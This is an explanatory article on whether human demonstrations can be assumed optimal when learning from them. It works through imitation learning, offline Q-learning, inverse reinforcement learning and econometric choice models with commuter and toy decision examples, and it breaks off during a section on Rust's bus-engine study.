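# Whether human demonstrations can be treated as optimal behaviour when learning from them

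## Demonstrations, rewards and the meanings of "optimal"

Learning from demonstrations is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from records of what people did. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them, such as a driver's turns on the way to work, a physician's treatment decisions or a pilot's movements of the stick. The demonstrator is the person (or sometimes the machine) who took the actions, whether expert or not. Economists have worked on nearly the same problem for longer, under other names. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) compares a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers with an engineer who watches experts fly a helicopter, because both want to infer people's goals from records of their decisions.

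A log of human demonstrations records situations and actions, but not how good the actions were. Anyone learning from it has to make an assumption about that, and the most convenient one is that the actions were optimal, meaning that no other action open to the person would have served better. This can mean several claims of very different strength, depending on whom the action is supposed to serve and by what measure, and the same evidence can support one claim and count against another. The standard model of sequential choice helps distinguish them.

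### The Markov decision process

A Markov decision process has five parts: a set of states (the situations a person can be in), a set of actions, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ giving the immediate payoff of each action in each state, and a discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that only the present state and action affect what comes next, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. With enough data, an observer can estimate a demonstrator's policy by counting how often they take each action in each state, but can't find the reward this way.

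The discount factor $\beta$ sets how much future rewards count. A reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\beta^t$, so with $\beta = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away is worth about 35% of the same reward now. A person with $\beta$ near 0 considers only the next step. For a short task that is sure to end, $\beta$ can be 1.

The value of a state under a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the expected sum of discounted rewards for someone who starts there and follows that policy. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same sum for someone who takes action $a$ first and follows the policy afterwards:

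$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_\pi(s')$$

Averaging the Q-values over the actions the policy picks gives back the value of the state. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s) \Big[ r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V_\pi(s') \Big]$$

The Bellman equation for the best policy looks almost the same:

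$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

The optimality equation replaces the fixed-policy equation's average over what the person does with a maximum over what the person could do. The fixed-policy equation holds for the values of any policy, even a drunk driver's. The optimality equation holds for a demonstrator's values only if the demonstrator never takes an action whose Q-value is lower than that of some alternative. Treating demonstrations as optimal means assuming that this condition is met. Under that assumption, each recorded action was worth at least as much as every alternative the person passed up, and these comparisons let a learner infer rewards from actions.

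A commuter reaches a junction where two roads lead to work. The lake road takes 30 minutes every day. The motorway takes 10 minutes as far as a bridge. On four mornings in five the bridge is clear and the rest of the trip takes 10 minutes; on the fifth there is a jam and the rest takes 30. Let each minute carry a reward of −1 and let $\beta$ be 1. The Q-value of the motorway is −10 + 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−30) = −24, and that of the lake road is −30. Under the best policy the junction is therefore worth −24. Now suppose the commuter takes the lake road on three mornings out of four. Under that policy the junction is worth 0.75 × (−30) + 0.25 × (−24) = −28.5. Both values are correct because they are for different policies. The commuter loses four and a half minutes a day on average compared with the best policy, and anyone who wants to call the behaviour optimal has to explain that loss.

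### Four claims in one word

"The demonstrator is optimal" can mean any of the following.

1. The actions maximise the task's official score, meaning the measure that an outside observer or the designer of the task applies.
2. The actions maximise the demonstrator's own reward, and the demonstrator has true beliefs about what follows each action.
3. The actions maximise the demonstrator's own reward given what the demonstrator believes, which may be false.
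4. The actions do one of these things up to random error.

The claims differ in which part of the optimality equation they change. Replacing the official score with the demonstrator's own reward changes the function $r$, and replacing true beliefs with false ones changes the probabilities $p$. Allowing for random error leaves $r$ and $p$ the same but no longer requires the demonstrator to always choose the maximising action.

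The official score for a commute is usually travel time. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended*, point out that route guidance in navigation apps assumes that drivers always want the fastest route. By that standard, taking the lake road is a mistake that adds six minutes to each trip.

But perhaps the commuter likes the lake, and the view makes up for 12 minutes of driving. The lake road then has a reward of −18 and the motorway −24, so taking the lake road is optimal under the commuter's own reward.

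Or the commuter cares only about travel time but believes, perhaps after one bad week, that the bridge jams on four mornings in five. With that belief the motorway is worth −10 + 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × (−30) = −36, so the lake road looks better. The choice follows from the belief, but the belief is wrong. Economists call the assumption that people's beliefs match the true probabilities rational expectations. Rawat and Rust (2026) call it a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work. Here, an observer who makes that assumption will mistake the commuter's false belief about the bridge for a fondness for lakes.

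Random error is the loosest of the four, and the easiest to overrate. Under the strict optimality equation, as Rawat and Rust note, one action will generally beat all the others, so an optimal person does the same thing every time the same state recurs. Real people vary, and the usual way to allow for this is noisy rationality, in which the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(Q/\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. (Econometricians reach the same formula through the soft Bellman equation, which replaces the sharp maximum with a smooth one.) Suppose the commuter knows the true odds, wants only to save time and sometimes takes the lake road out of distraction. A $\sigma$ of about 5.5 minutes then puts the car on the lake road one morning in four. No value of $\sigma$ puts it there three mornings in four, because the better action is always the more likely one under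 this formula. As the noise grows, the lake road's share approaches one half but never passes it. Random error can therefore explain occasional lapses, but a settled habit of taking the worse road needs some other explanation.

Steinhardt and Evans, two machine-learning researchers, give another example of the same ambiguity. Someone takes a drug that is widely known not to work. The person may believe that it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want the side effects. The official score is presumably recovery, and by that measure the action is poor in all three cases, but each case implies something different about what the person wants.

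### What commuters do

*Understanding individual routing behaviour* (Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2016) used GPS to follow 526 private cars in four cities over 18 months and compared each driver's favourite route for a regular trip with the suggestions of a popular online routing service. The favourite differed from the service's first suggestion in about 53% of cases, and in about 34% the driver's routes matched none of the up to three alternatives it offered. *Deviation between Actual and Shortest Travel Time Paths for Commuters* (2018) similarly reports that most commuters in Minneapolis–St. Paul took paths longer than the shortest one.

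This is solid evidence that drivers are not optimal by the official score, although, as Lima and colleagues note, "optimal" here means optimal according to one company's traffic model. It is also evidence against the idea that drivers aim for the fastest route and miss at random. For about a third of regular trips, the driver always took the same route, and one route tended to dominate once a driver had made the same journey more than 20 times. If drivers were deviating at random from the service's ranking, their most common route would be the service's top route, but more than half the time it was not. The same figures are very weak evidence that drivers are not optimal by their own reward. Lima and colleagues list ordinary reasons for a detour, such as dropping off a passenger, stopping at a favourite place or avoiding a high-crime street, and GPS traces record none of them.

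The better evidence for false beliefs comes from *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, by Larcom, Rauch and Willems, which studied a strike on the London Underground that forced many commuters to try new routes. Some of them kept their new route after the strike ended. Because these commuters compared the two routes themselves, we can conclude without an outsider's score that their old route was not the best available by their own standard, and that they had not known it. The effect was larger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, as one would expect if bad information was the cause. The study also casts some doubt on the weaker claim that these commuters had chosen well given what they believed. A careful person who is unsure about the alternatives tries a few of them unless trying is too much trouble, and Larcom and colleagues think the effort of searching is unlikely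 to explain the whole pattern.

### Why the claims come apart

The official score doesn't prove whether a person chose sensibly or got what they wanted. The commuter who is wrong about the bridge scores badly but chooses perfectly given their beliefs. A commuter who loves the lake but misses the turning ends up on the motorway and scores well, saving six minutes on average, but has failed by their own standard.

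The demonstrator's own reward matches the official score only when the demonstrator cares about nothing but the score. Chess comes close to this, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but most of what people do has no agreed score. Even a chess player who cares only about winning can misjudge a position.

Replacing the official score with the demonstrator's own reward makes the claim of optimality empty if that reward can be anything. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965) made this point for engineers in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA. They noted that with a free choice of loss function (a reward with the sign reversed), one can declare any control system optimal, even an unstable one. Similarly, the commuter's lake view was valued at 12 minutes only to make the commuter's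 choice optimal. Evidence could refute the claim that people maximise their own reward only if somebody specifies which rewards are allowed, or holds the reward fixed while the circumstances change.

### Copying a skill and finding out what someone wants

People learn from demonstrations for two different purposes. Ramachandran and Amir, who brought Bayesian statistics to the problem, note that sometimes the goal is to learn the rewards themselves, such as a person's preferences, and sometimes it is to learn a policy from an expert. These purposes call for different claims about the demonstrator.

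The simplest way to reproduce a skill is behavioural cloning, which means learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state without using a reward. Rawat and Rust say that this does not require assuming the actions were optimal. The assumption matters again when someone wants the copy to do the job well. A faithful copy of the commuter takes the lake road three mornings in four and averages 28.5 minutes, which is fine for predicting traffic but poor for running a courier service, where the demonstrator needs to do well by the official score.

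A reward function can also be a means of learning a skill. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify how much each consideration should count. They treated the expert as trying to maximise an unknown weighted sum of known features, and used the demonstrations to infer a reward from which a program could learn the task. Errors in the inferred weights do little harm if the program still drives as well as the expert, at least on the same roads.

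For the other purpose, failure means inferring the wrong reward, and the commuter's travel time no longer matters. Avoiding that failure requires the right account of how this person's wishes and beliefs produce actions. Suppose the city widens the bridge, the jams stop, and the motorway now takes 20 minutes every day. The lake-lover still prefers the lake road, which scores −18 against the motorway's −20. The commuter who was wrong about the jams wants the motorway once told that they have stopped. Their records could have been identical before the bridge was widened, so an automated car that had inferred "likes the lake" from those records would now waste ten minutes of the second commuter's time each morning. Steinhardt and Evans describe a smaller example of the same error, in which a person walks to a café that has already closed and a program that assumes the person has full knowledge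 infers that they wanted a walk.

### History

The idea of working backwards from behaviour to its purpose is older than machine learning. Kalaba and Bellman (1963), in *An inverse problem in dynamic programming and automatic control*, started from an optimal policy and looked for the criteria that would lead to it. A year later, in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, the control theorist Rudolf Kalman (1964) posed the inverse problem of optimal control, which is to find every performance index for which a given control law is optimal. He solved it for linear systems with quadratic losses and a single control variable. Obermayer and Muckler soon applied the method to human operators, assuming that they try to optimise, and got inconclusive results. Working separately in econometrics, John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of single choices to sequences of choices in 1987. This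 helped to found the field of dynamic discrete choice, in which researchers infer preferences from behaviour they assume to be optimal. In computer science, Stuart Russell raised the question in a conference paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms for extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". They wanted both to acquire skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system is optimising. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they also identified suboptimal demonstrators as an important problem for later work.

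## Where learning methods assume an optimal demonstrator

Ng and Russell's algorithms assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally, but many methods that learn from demonstrations need only a weaker assumption, and some need no assumption about optimality. One can tell what a method assumes from the line in its algorithm where a demonstrated action changes a value or a reward. A problem with two decisions is enough to show the differences.

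In state A, a person can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, or wait, which gives 0 and leads to state B. In B, the person can take, which gives 3, or skip, which gives 0, and both end the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose we have records of 100 runs by one demonstrator, who stopped in 40, waited and then took in 20, and waited and then skipped in 40. The best policy is to wait and then take, which has an expected return of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The demonstrator's own policy has an expected return of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.94, because taking one time in three gives an average reward of 1 in B.

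### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning adjusts a policy $\pi_\theta$ until it gives the recorded actions as high a probability as possible. That means minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i|s_i)$$

For continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (Nair, McGrew and colleagues, 2017) uses the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. Neither formula contains a reward or a Q-value, so cloning does not need to assume that the demonstrator is optimal. With enough data, the clone stops 40% of the time, takes a third of the time at B, and earns 0.94, the same as its source.

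An engineer can reintroduce the assumption of optimality while trying to remove human noise. If they make the clone pick the demonstrator's most common action in each state, it will wait and then skip every time and earn nothing. Picking the most common action is safe only if that action is also a good one.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies imitation with a single decision, such as training a language model on expert answers to questions. The learner's expected reward must only fall no more than a small $\varepsilon$ below the demonstrator's, so the target is lower when the demonstrator is worse. The paper's method still needs less data when the demonstrator is optimal, because the number of demonstrations needed then grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, rather than up to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the shortfall to a tenth therefore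 takes ten times the data with an optimal demonstrator and up to a hundred times otherwise.

Joshi and colleagues also show that cloning depends on a different assumption, about the demonstrator's habits. Cloning maximises the likelihood of the recorded answers, which works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class. But a mathematics problem can have millions of correct write-ups, and the rule for what counts as correct may be much simpler than any one expert's style. They prove that likelihood maximisation can fail when only the reward belongs to a small known class, and they give another method that succeeds.

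### Two ways to look ahead

If the records include rewards, a learner can try to do better than its source by estimating Q-values. It does this with backups. A backup revises the Q-value of an action using the reward that followed and the estimated value of the next state. Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ earned $r$ and led to $s'$, where the demonstrator then chose $a'$. The learner can use the demonstrator's next action,

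$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \beta\, Q(s',a')$$

or the action with the highest estimated value,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \beta \max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

where the arrow means that the learner moves its estimate towards the right-hand side and averages over the records. These are sampled versions of the fixed-policy Bellman equation and the optimality equation.

For waiting in A, the demonstrator's-action backup gives 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the 20 runs where the person took and 0 in the 40 where they skipped. The average over all 60 runs is 0.9, less than the 1 for stopping. The maximising backup gives 2.7 in every run.

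The figure of 0.9 is correct for someone who will keep behaving like the demonstrator. A program that chooses at A and then hands over to the demonstrator at B should stop at A. The figure is wrong only as an estimate of what waiting could be worth to a program that makes both choices. The two backups agree when the demonstrator takes a best action in every state that can follow, so this method assumes optimality when someone reads the demonstrator's Q-values as the best attainable ones.

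A demonstrator doesn't have to be very good for a learner to rank the actions correctly, though. Waiting has a higher Q-value than stopping if the demonstrator chooses "take" on more than about 37% of visits to B. A demonstrator just above that threshold would still miss most of the available reward, but a learner that chose the action with the higher Q-value in each state would find the best policy from their records.

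Policy iteration can also get from 0.9 to 2.7, without putting a maximum inside the backup. Rawat and Rust describe this method, which Howard published in 1960. It computes the value of a policy, switches to the highest-valued action in each state and then computes the value of the new policy. Starting from the demonstrator's policy, the first round switches to stopping at A and taking at B. Because the new policy always takes at B, waiting at A is now worth 2.7, so the second round switches to waiting there. A learner that quits after one round earns 1, barely more than the clone.

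The demonstrator's next action can lead directly to optimal values in one case, when the demonstrator chooses by noisy rationality. Kang shows that the soft Bellman equation can then use that action if the backup adds a correction of $-\log \pi(a'|s')$ (with the noise scale set to 1). Someone who knows the payoffs and skips twice as often as they take does not choose this way.

### Actions that the records never show

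The demonstrator usually skipped, but this doesn't affect the maximising backup. They took in 20 runs, and because the payoff is fixed, one would have been enough to show that taking yields 3. Offline Q-learning needs coverage, meaning records of the actions whose values it compares. The standard guarantee for Q-learning, as Rawat and Rust state it, requires every state-action pair to recur infinitely often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes fitted Q-iteration, which applies the maximising backup repeatedly to a fixed dataset by regression. It works well when coverage is good and gets worse as the gaps grow.

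Suppose B has a third action, leaping, which gives a reward of −10 and is missing from the records because the demonstrator never took it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proves that Q-learning with a finite table and a fixed set of records converges to the optimal values of a substitute problem. In that problem, the observed frequencies replace the true transition probabilities, and any action missing from the records ends the run with a reward equal to its initial Q-value. If the table starts at 5, the value of leaping stays at 5. The maximising backup then values waiting at 4.5, so the program waits, leaps and receives −10.

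Starting the table at zero would prevent this failure. With a neural network, the designer has much less control over the values of untried actions, because the network extrapolates them from the actions it has seen. Those estimates can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum favours the ones that are too high. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will be +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that further backups then carry the inflated value to earlier states.

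The same problem affects actions that appear only a few times, though less severely. The commuter's motorway trip averages 24 minutes because the bridge jams one day in five. With only three recorded motorway trips, there is a 51% chance that none included a jam, in which case the learner will estimate the trip at 20 minutes.

A program that can act in the world eventually tries an action it has overrated and learns the action's real value. A program that learns offline has only the records, so its error goes uncorrected. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two programs with the same learning algorithm on the same growing set of records, but only one program chose the actions that were recorded. The other did worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged.

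They also gave a learner a million steps recorded from a fully trained program that acted as the expert. The learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others whose value it overestimated, and failed to learn the task. Better demonstrations can therefore make learning harder with an unrestricted maximising backup. In the two-step problem, an optimal demonstrator always waits and takes, so the records would contain no examples of stopping, skipping or leaping. Deliberately adding variety does not reliably fix this, because value estimates were also unstable on a dataset they collected with heavy random noise in the actions.

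The usual remedy is to keep the learner near the recorded actions. Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the maximum to actions that resemble those in the data. They proved that, for finite problems without randomness, the learned policy does at least as well as the demonstrator from any recorded state. At B this leaves only taking and skipping, so waiting is valued at 2.7. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that only unfamiliar actions cause this problem during training, because the backups only look up states in the data. Unfamiliar states become a problem later, when the learned policy acts and can reach them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, ranks the error from unfamiliar actions among the largest obstacles to using these methods in practice.

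With that restriction, offline Q-learning assumes that the demonstrator sometimes chose the right action, which is much weaker than assuming optimality. This assumption can still fail. If the demonstrator had skipped on all 60 visits to B, no restricted learner could have discovered that taking gives a reward of 3.

### Margin losses

Another way to control the untried actions is to assume that the demonstrated action beats them. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, did this for Atari games. Their program first trains on human play alone and then plays for itself. They warned that on human records alone, the maximising backup would pick the highest of many values that no data had tied to reality. To prevent this they added a margin loss:

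$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and $\ell(a_E,a)$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's Q-value is at least 0.8 above all the others. This directly assumes that the demonstrated action is optimal, and the condition is somewhat stronger than optimality, since an optimal action may be tied with another.

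At B, the person took in some records and skipped in others. With the true values of 3 for taking and 0 for skipping, a record in which they took has a loss of max(3, 0.8) − 3 = 0, and a record in which they skipped has a loss of max(3.8, 0) − 0 = 3.8. Skipping is twice as common, so the average margin loss is lowest when the Q-value for skipping is 0.8 above the Q-value for taking. A learner trained on the margin loss alone would therefore prefer skipping, which is the demonstrator's usual mistake.

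Hester and colleagues add the margin loss to the squared errors of a one-step and a ten-step maximising backup and to a small penalty on the size of the network's weights. Minimising the backup errors moves the Q-values towards the observed rewards, and the result depends on how much weight each term gets. A simplified version uses a table of values at B and minimises the average squared error plus the average margin loss, weighted equally. This gives taking a value of 2 and skipping a value of 0.5. The ranking is right, but both values are wrong, and the maximising backup passes 1.8 back to A instead of 2.7. If the margin loss has more than four times the weight of the squared error, the ranking flips and the learner skips.

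The same loss works well for leaping. No record contains that action, so no backup can lower its starting value of 5, but the margin loss pushes that value at least 0.8 below the value of taking. Unfortunately, it would do the same to a good action that the demonstrator had never tried. The loss doesn't depend on whether people avoided an action because it was bad or because they hadn't thought of it.

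Nair and colleagues object that the margin loss can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator. This is true when the loss has a large enough weight, but not in general, since Hester and colleagues' program beat the best human demonstration in 14 of 42 games. Their program applies the margin loss only to human records. As it plays, it also collects its own experience, which it learns from using only the backups and the weight penalty, and this experience can outweigh the human mistakes.

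### The Q-filter

Nair and colleagues wanted a program to use demonstrations without being tied to their errors. They recorded 100 demonstrations per task from a person who controlled a simulated robot arm in virtual reality, and many were poor. In a task that required sliding a puck to a target, only 7 of the 100 succeeded. Their learner has a policy and a critic, which is a network that estimates Q-values. A plain cloning loss, they found, keeps pulling the policy back to the demonstrations and stops it from getting much better than they are. They therefore switch the loss off wherever the critic gives the policy's own action an equal or higher value:

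$$L = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

The last factor, the Q-filter, equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the same rule governs the choice at B, the critic has the right values, and the policy currently skips. The 20 records of taking pass the filter and move the policy towards taking, while the filter removes the 40 records of skipping. Once the policy takes, the filter removes all 60 records and the program learns from reward alone.

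This method assumes that the critic can identify when the demonstrator did better, instead of assuming that the demonstrator is optimal. Early in training, the critic often can't. If it values skipping at 0.5 and taking at 0, the filter keeps the bad records and drops the good ones. Overrating an untried action does more harm. If the policy leaps and the critic values leaping at 5, the filter drops every demonstration at B just when the learner most needs one. The robot of Nair and colleagues could correct such errors by practising in simulation, but a learner with only a fixed set of records could not.

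Later experience with the filter is mixed. *SCAPE* (2021) adopted the filter because its demonstrations were suboptimal, but notes that switching the imitation loss fully on and off tends to make training oscillate. In *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023), all results were worse with the filter than with gradually reducing the imitation loss. The paper gives two possible reasons, the abrupt switch and the critic's early errors, but its comparison doesn't separate them.

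### Inequalities on the reward

The Q-value methods discussed so far can all check demonstrations against the reward. Inverse reinforcement learning cannot, so it depends much more heavily on the demonstrator being optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the main steps of the short derivation.

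Take a finite problem in which the reward depends only on the state, and write the rewards as a vector $R$. Let the demonstrator always choose the same action in a given state, and label the actions so that this one is $a_1$ everywhere. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with one row for each current state. The fixed-policy Bellman equation is then $V = R + \beta P_{a_1} V$. Solving it gives

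$$V = (I - \beta P_{a_1})^{-1} R$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when $\beta$ is below 1.

The optimality assumption enters on the next line. If $a_1$ is a best action in every state, then for every alternative $a$,

$$R + \beta P_{a_1} V \succeq R + \beta P_a V$$

where $\succeq$ means that the inequality holds in each state. The rewards cancel and, if $\beta$ is positive, it divides out. Substituting the solution for $V$ leaves

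$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \beta P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

These conditions are also sufficient, because if no single change of action improves on the policy in any state, the policy's values satisfy the optimality equation. The conditions are linear in $R$, so a computer can handle them easily.

In the two-step problem the rewards belong to actions, so comparing Q-values directly is simpler. Suppose the demonstrator always waits and then takes. An observer who doesn't know the payoffs can conclude that $r_{\text{take}} \ge r_{\text{skip}}$ and that $r_{\text{wait}} + 0.9\, r_{\text{take}} \ge r_{\text{stop}}$. The true rewards satisfy both inequalities, but so would a reward of zero for every action or a reward of 1,000 for taking.

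The recorded demonstrator uses both actions in both states, which an optimal person does only when the actions are equally good. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general condition for problems with a fixed number of steps: any action the demonstrator uses must have a Q-value equal to the value of the state, and no unused action may have a higher one. The inequalities therefore become equations, $r_{\text{take}} = r_{\text{skip}}$ and $r_{\text{stop}} = r_{\text{wait}} + 0.9\, r_{\text{take}}$. The true rewards violate both. An observer who assumes optimality must conclude that this person doesn't care whether they get 3 or nothing, and will become more certain of this after seeing more runs.

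The inequalities can also be satisfied when the assumption is false, so they cannot be used to detect the error. Obermayer and Muckler noted that the behaviour of any control system is optimal by some measure, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy is optimal under some reward. One such reward assigns 0 to the actions the policy uses and −1 to all others. If the policy never randomises, it is the only optimal policy under this reward, so excluding rewards that treat all actions alike would still not expose a bad demonstrator.

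Many rewards satisfy the inequalities, so an algorithm also has to choose among them. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell originally proposed choosing the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This resembles the margin loss for Q-values and has a similar weakness. Rawat and Rust also report a 2010 objection from Ziebart and colleagues that choosing by margin assumes the demonstration is clearly best, whereas real demonstrations are noisy and people care about things the model leaves out. To address this, maximum-entropy methods replaced the inequalities with noisy rationality.

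Abbeel and Ng also assumed an expert who tries to maximise a reward, but their main guarantee does not depend on the expert succeeding. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of known features, so a policy's value is the same weighted sum of the discounted amounts of each feature it collects. A learner that matches the demonstrator's amounts therefore has the same value as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* guarantees performance close to the expert's even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's reward. If the expert performs badly, the learner will do about as badly.

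*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) shows the difference between copying a demonstrator and inferring a reward in a single objective. The objective adds the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions to a penalty for violating the soft Bellman equation. Minimising the likelihood term alone is behavioural cloning. Adding the penalty means assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing a reward over time, and Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is strictly the easier problem. A recovered reward can be worth the extra assumption because a program can use it to work out a new policy after the environment changes, which a clone cannot do.

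### The methods compared

| Method | What it assumes about the demonstrator | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nothing, to copy; good performance, if the copy is to do well | Repeats the demonstrator's mistakes |
| Demonstrator's-action backup | Optimal choices from the next state on, if the result is to be the best value | Undervalues actions that lead to states where the demonstrator errs |
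| Maximising backup | Some records of good actions, and of the alternatives | Overrates actions that the records never show |
| Maximising backup restricted to recorded actions | Some records of good actions | Misses good actions that nobody tried |
| Margin loss | The demonstrated action beats every other by a fixed amount | Ranks a common mistake above the right action if its weight is too high |
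| Q-filter | Some demonstrated actions beat the learner's own, and the critic can tell which | Keeps the wrong records while the critic is inaccurate |
| Inverse reinforcement learning by inequalities | Every action the demonstrator uses is optimal | Rules out the true reward |
| Feature matching | Nothing beyond a reward made of known features | Does no better than the demonstrator |

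## Econometrics: inferring rewards from choices assumed optimal

Under Ng and Russell's inequalities, a person who takes different actions in the same state must be indifferent between them. Econometricians faced the same problem in the 1980s and kept the assumption of full optimality by supposing that the person knows something relevant to the choice that the data leave out. For example, a commuter who takes the lake road one morning in four may have a parcel to drop off on those mornings. The commuter's choices would then be optimal every time, but they would look random to an analyst who sees only which road the commuter takes.

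The central idea of dynamic discrete choice is to infer people's rewards from their choices by assuming those choices are optimal. Economists want to know preferences, not just habits, because they often have to predict how people will respond to something new. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so its history holds little evidence about how people would respond to a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same consumers would do under other rates.

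### Hidden payoffs and the softmax formula

Suppose that before each choice the person sees a payoff shock $\varepsilon(a)$ for every available action, an extra reward or cost that applies only to that choice. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ then gives an immediate reward of $r(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$. The person picks the action with the largest $Q(s,a) + \varepsilon(a)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the ordinary reward $r(s,a)$ plus the value expected from later choices, including the benefit of responding to future shocks.

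The analyst never sees the shocks and has to assume a distribution for them. The usual choice is the Gumbel or type 1 extreme-value distribution, with a separate, independent draw for each action on each occasion. If the shocks have mean zero and scale 1, a shock falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-(x+\gamma)})$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The total for one action, $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, therefore falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{Q(s,a)}e^{-(x+\gamma)})$. The best total falls below $x$ only if all of them do, and because the draws are independent, the probabilities multiply:

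$$P(\text{best total} \le x) = \exp\Big(-e^{-(x+\gamma)} \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}\Big)$$

This is the formula for a single action, with $\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$ in place of $e^{Q(s,a)}$. The total for one action has mean $Q(s,a)$, so the best total has mean $\log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$.

To find how often action $a$ wins, take the probability density of its total at $x$, multiply by the probability that every other total is below $x$, and integrate over $x$. The product turns out to be the density of the best total times a constant, $e^{Q(s,a)}/\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}$. A density integrates to 1, so only the constant remains. With a general scale $\sigma$, the choice probability is

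$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)}{\sum_b \exp(Q(s,b)/\sigma)}$$

This is the softmax formula of noisy rationality, but nobody in the derivation made a mistake. The mean of the best total gives the value of the state before the shocks arrive, which yields the soft Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp\Big(\Big[r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big]/\sigma\Big)$$

The right-hand side is at least the ordinary maximum, and Kang shows that it exceeds that maximum by at most $\sigma$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. Two equally good actions are together worth $0.69\sigma$ more than one alone, because the person can choose between them after seeing the shocks.

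The formula ranks the actions in the wrong order for the demonstrator in the two-step problem, who skipped 40 times and took 20 times in state B. Both actions end the run, so their Q-values equal their rewards, and odds of two to one imply that the reward for skipping is $\sigma \log 2 \approx 0.69\sigma$ higher than the reward for taking. The true rewards were 0 for skipping and 3 for taking. The shock model therefore implies that this person prefers the worse action, whereas strict optimality implied that they were indifferent.

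### Harold Zurcher's buses

The best-known application is Rust (1987), *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, which modelled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company of Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. The state was the mileage since the last replacement, divided into 90 intervals of 5,000 miles. An old engine costs more to run, and a breakdown also loses the company some goodwill among its passengers. A replacement costs thousands of dollars but sets the mileage back to zero. Rust used ten years of records on 104 buses, a total of 8,156 bus-months.

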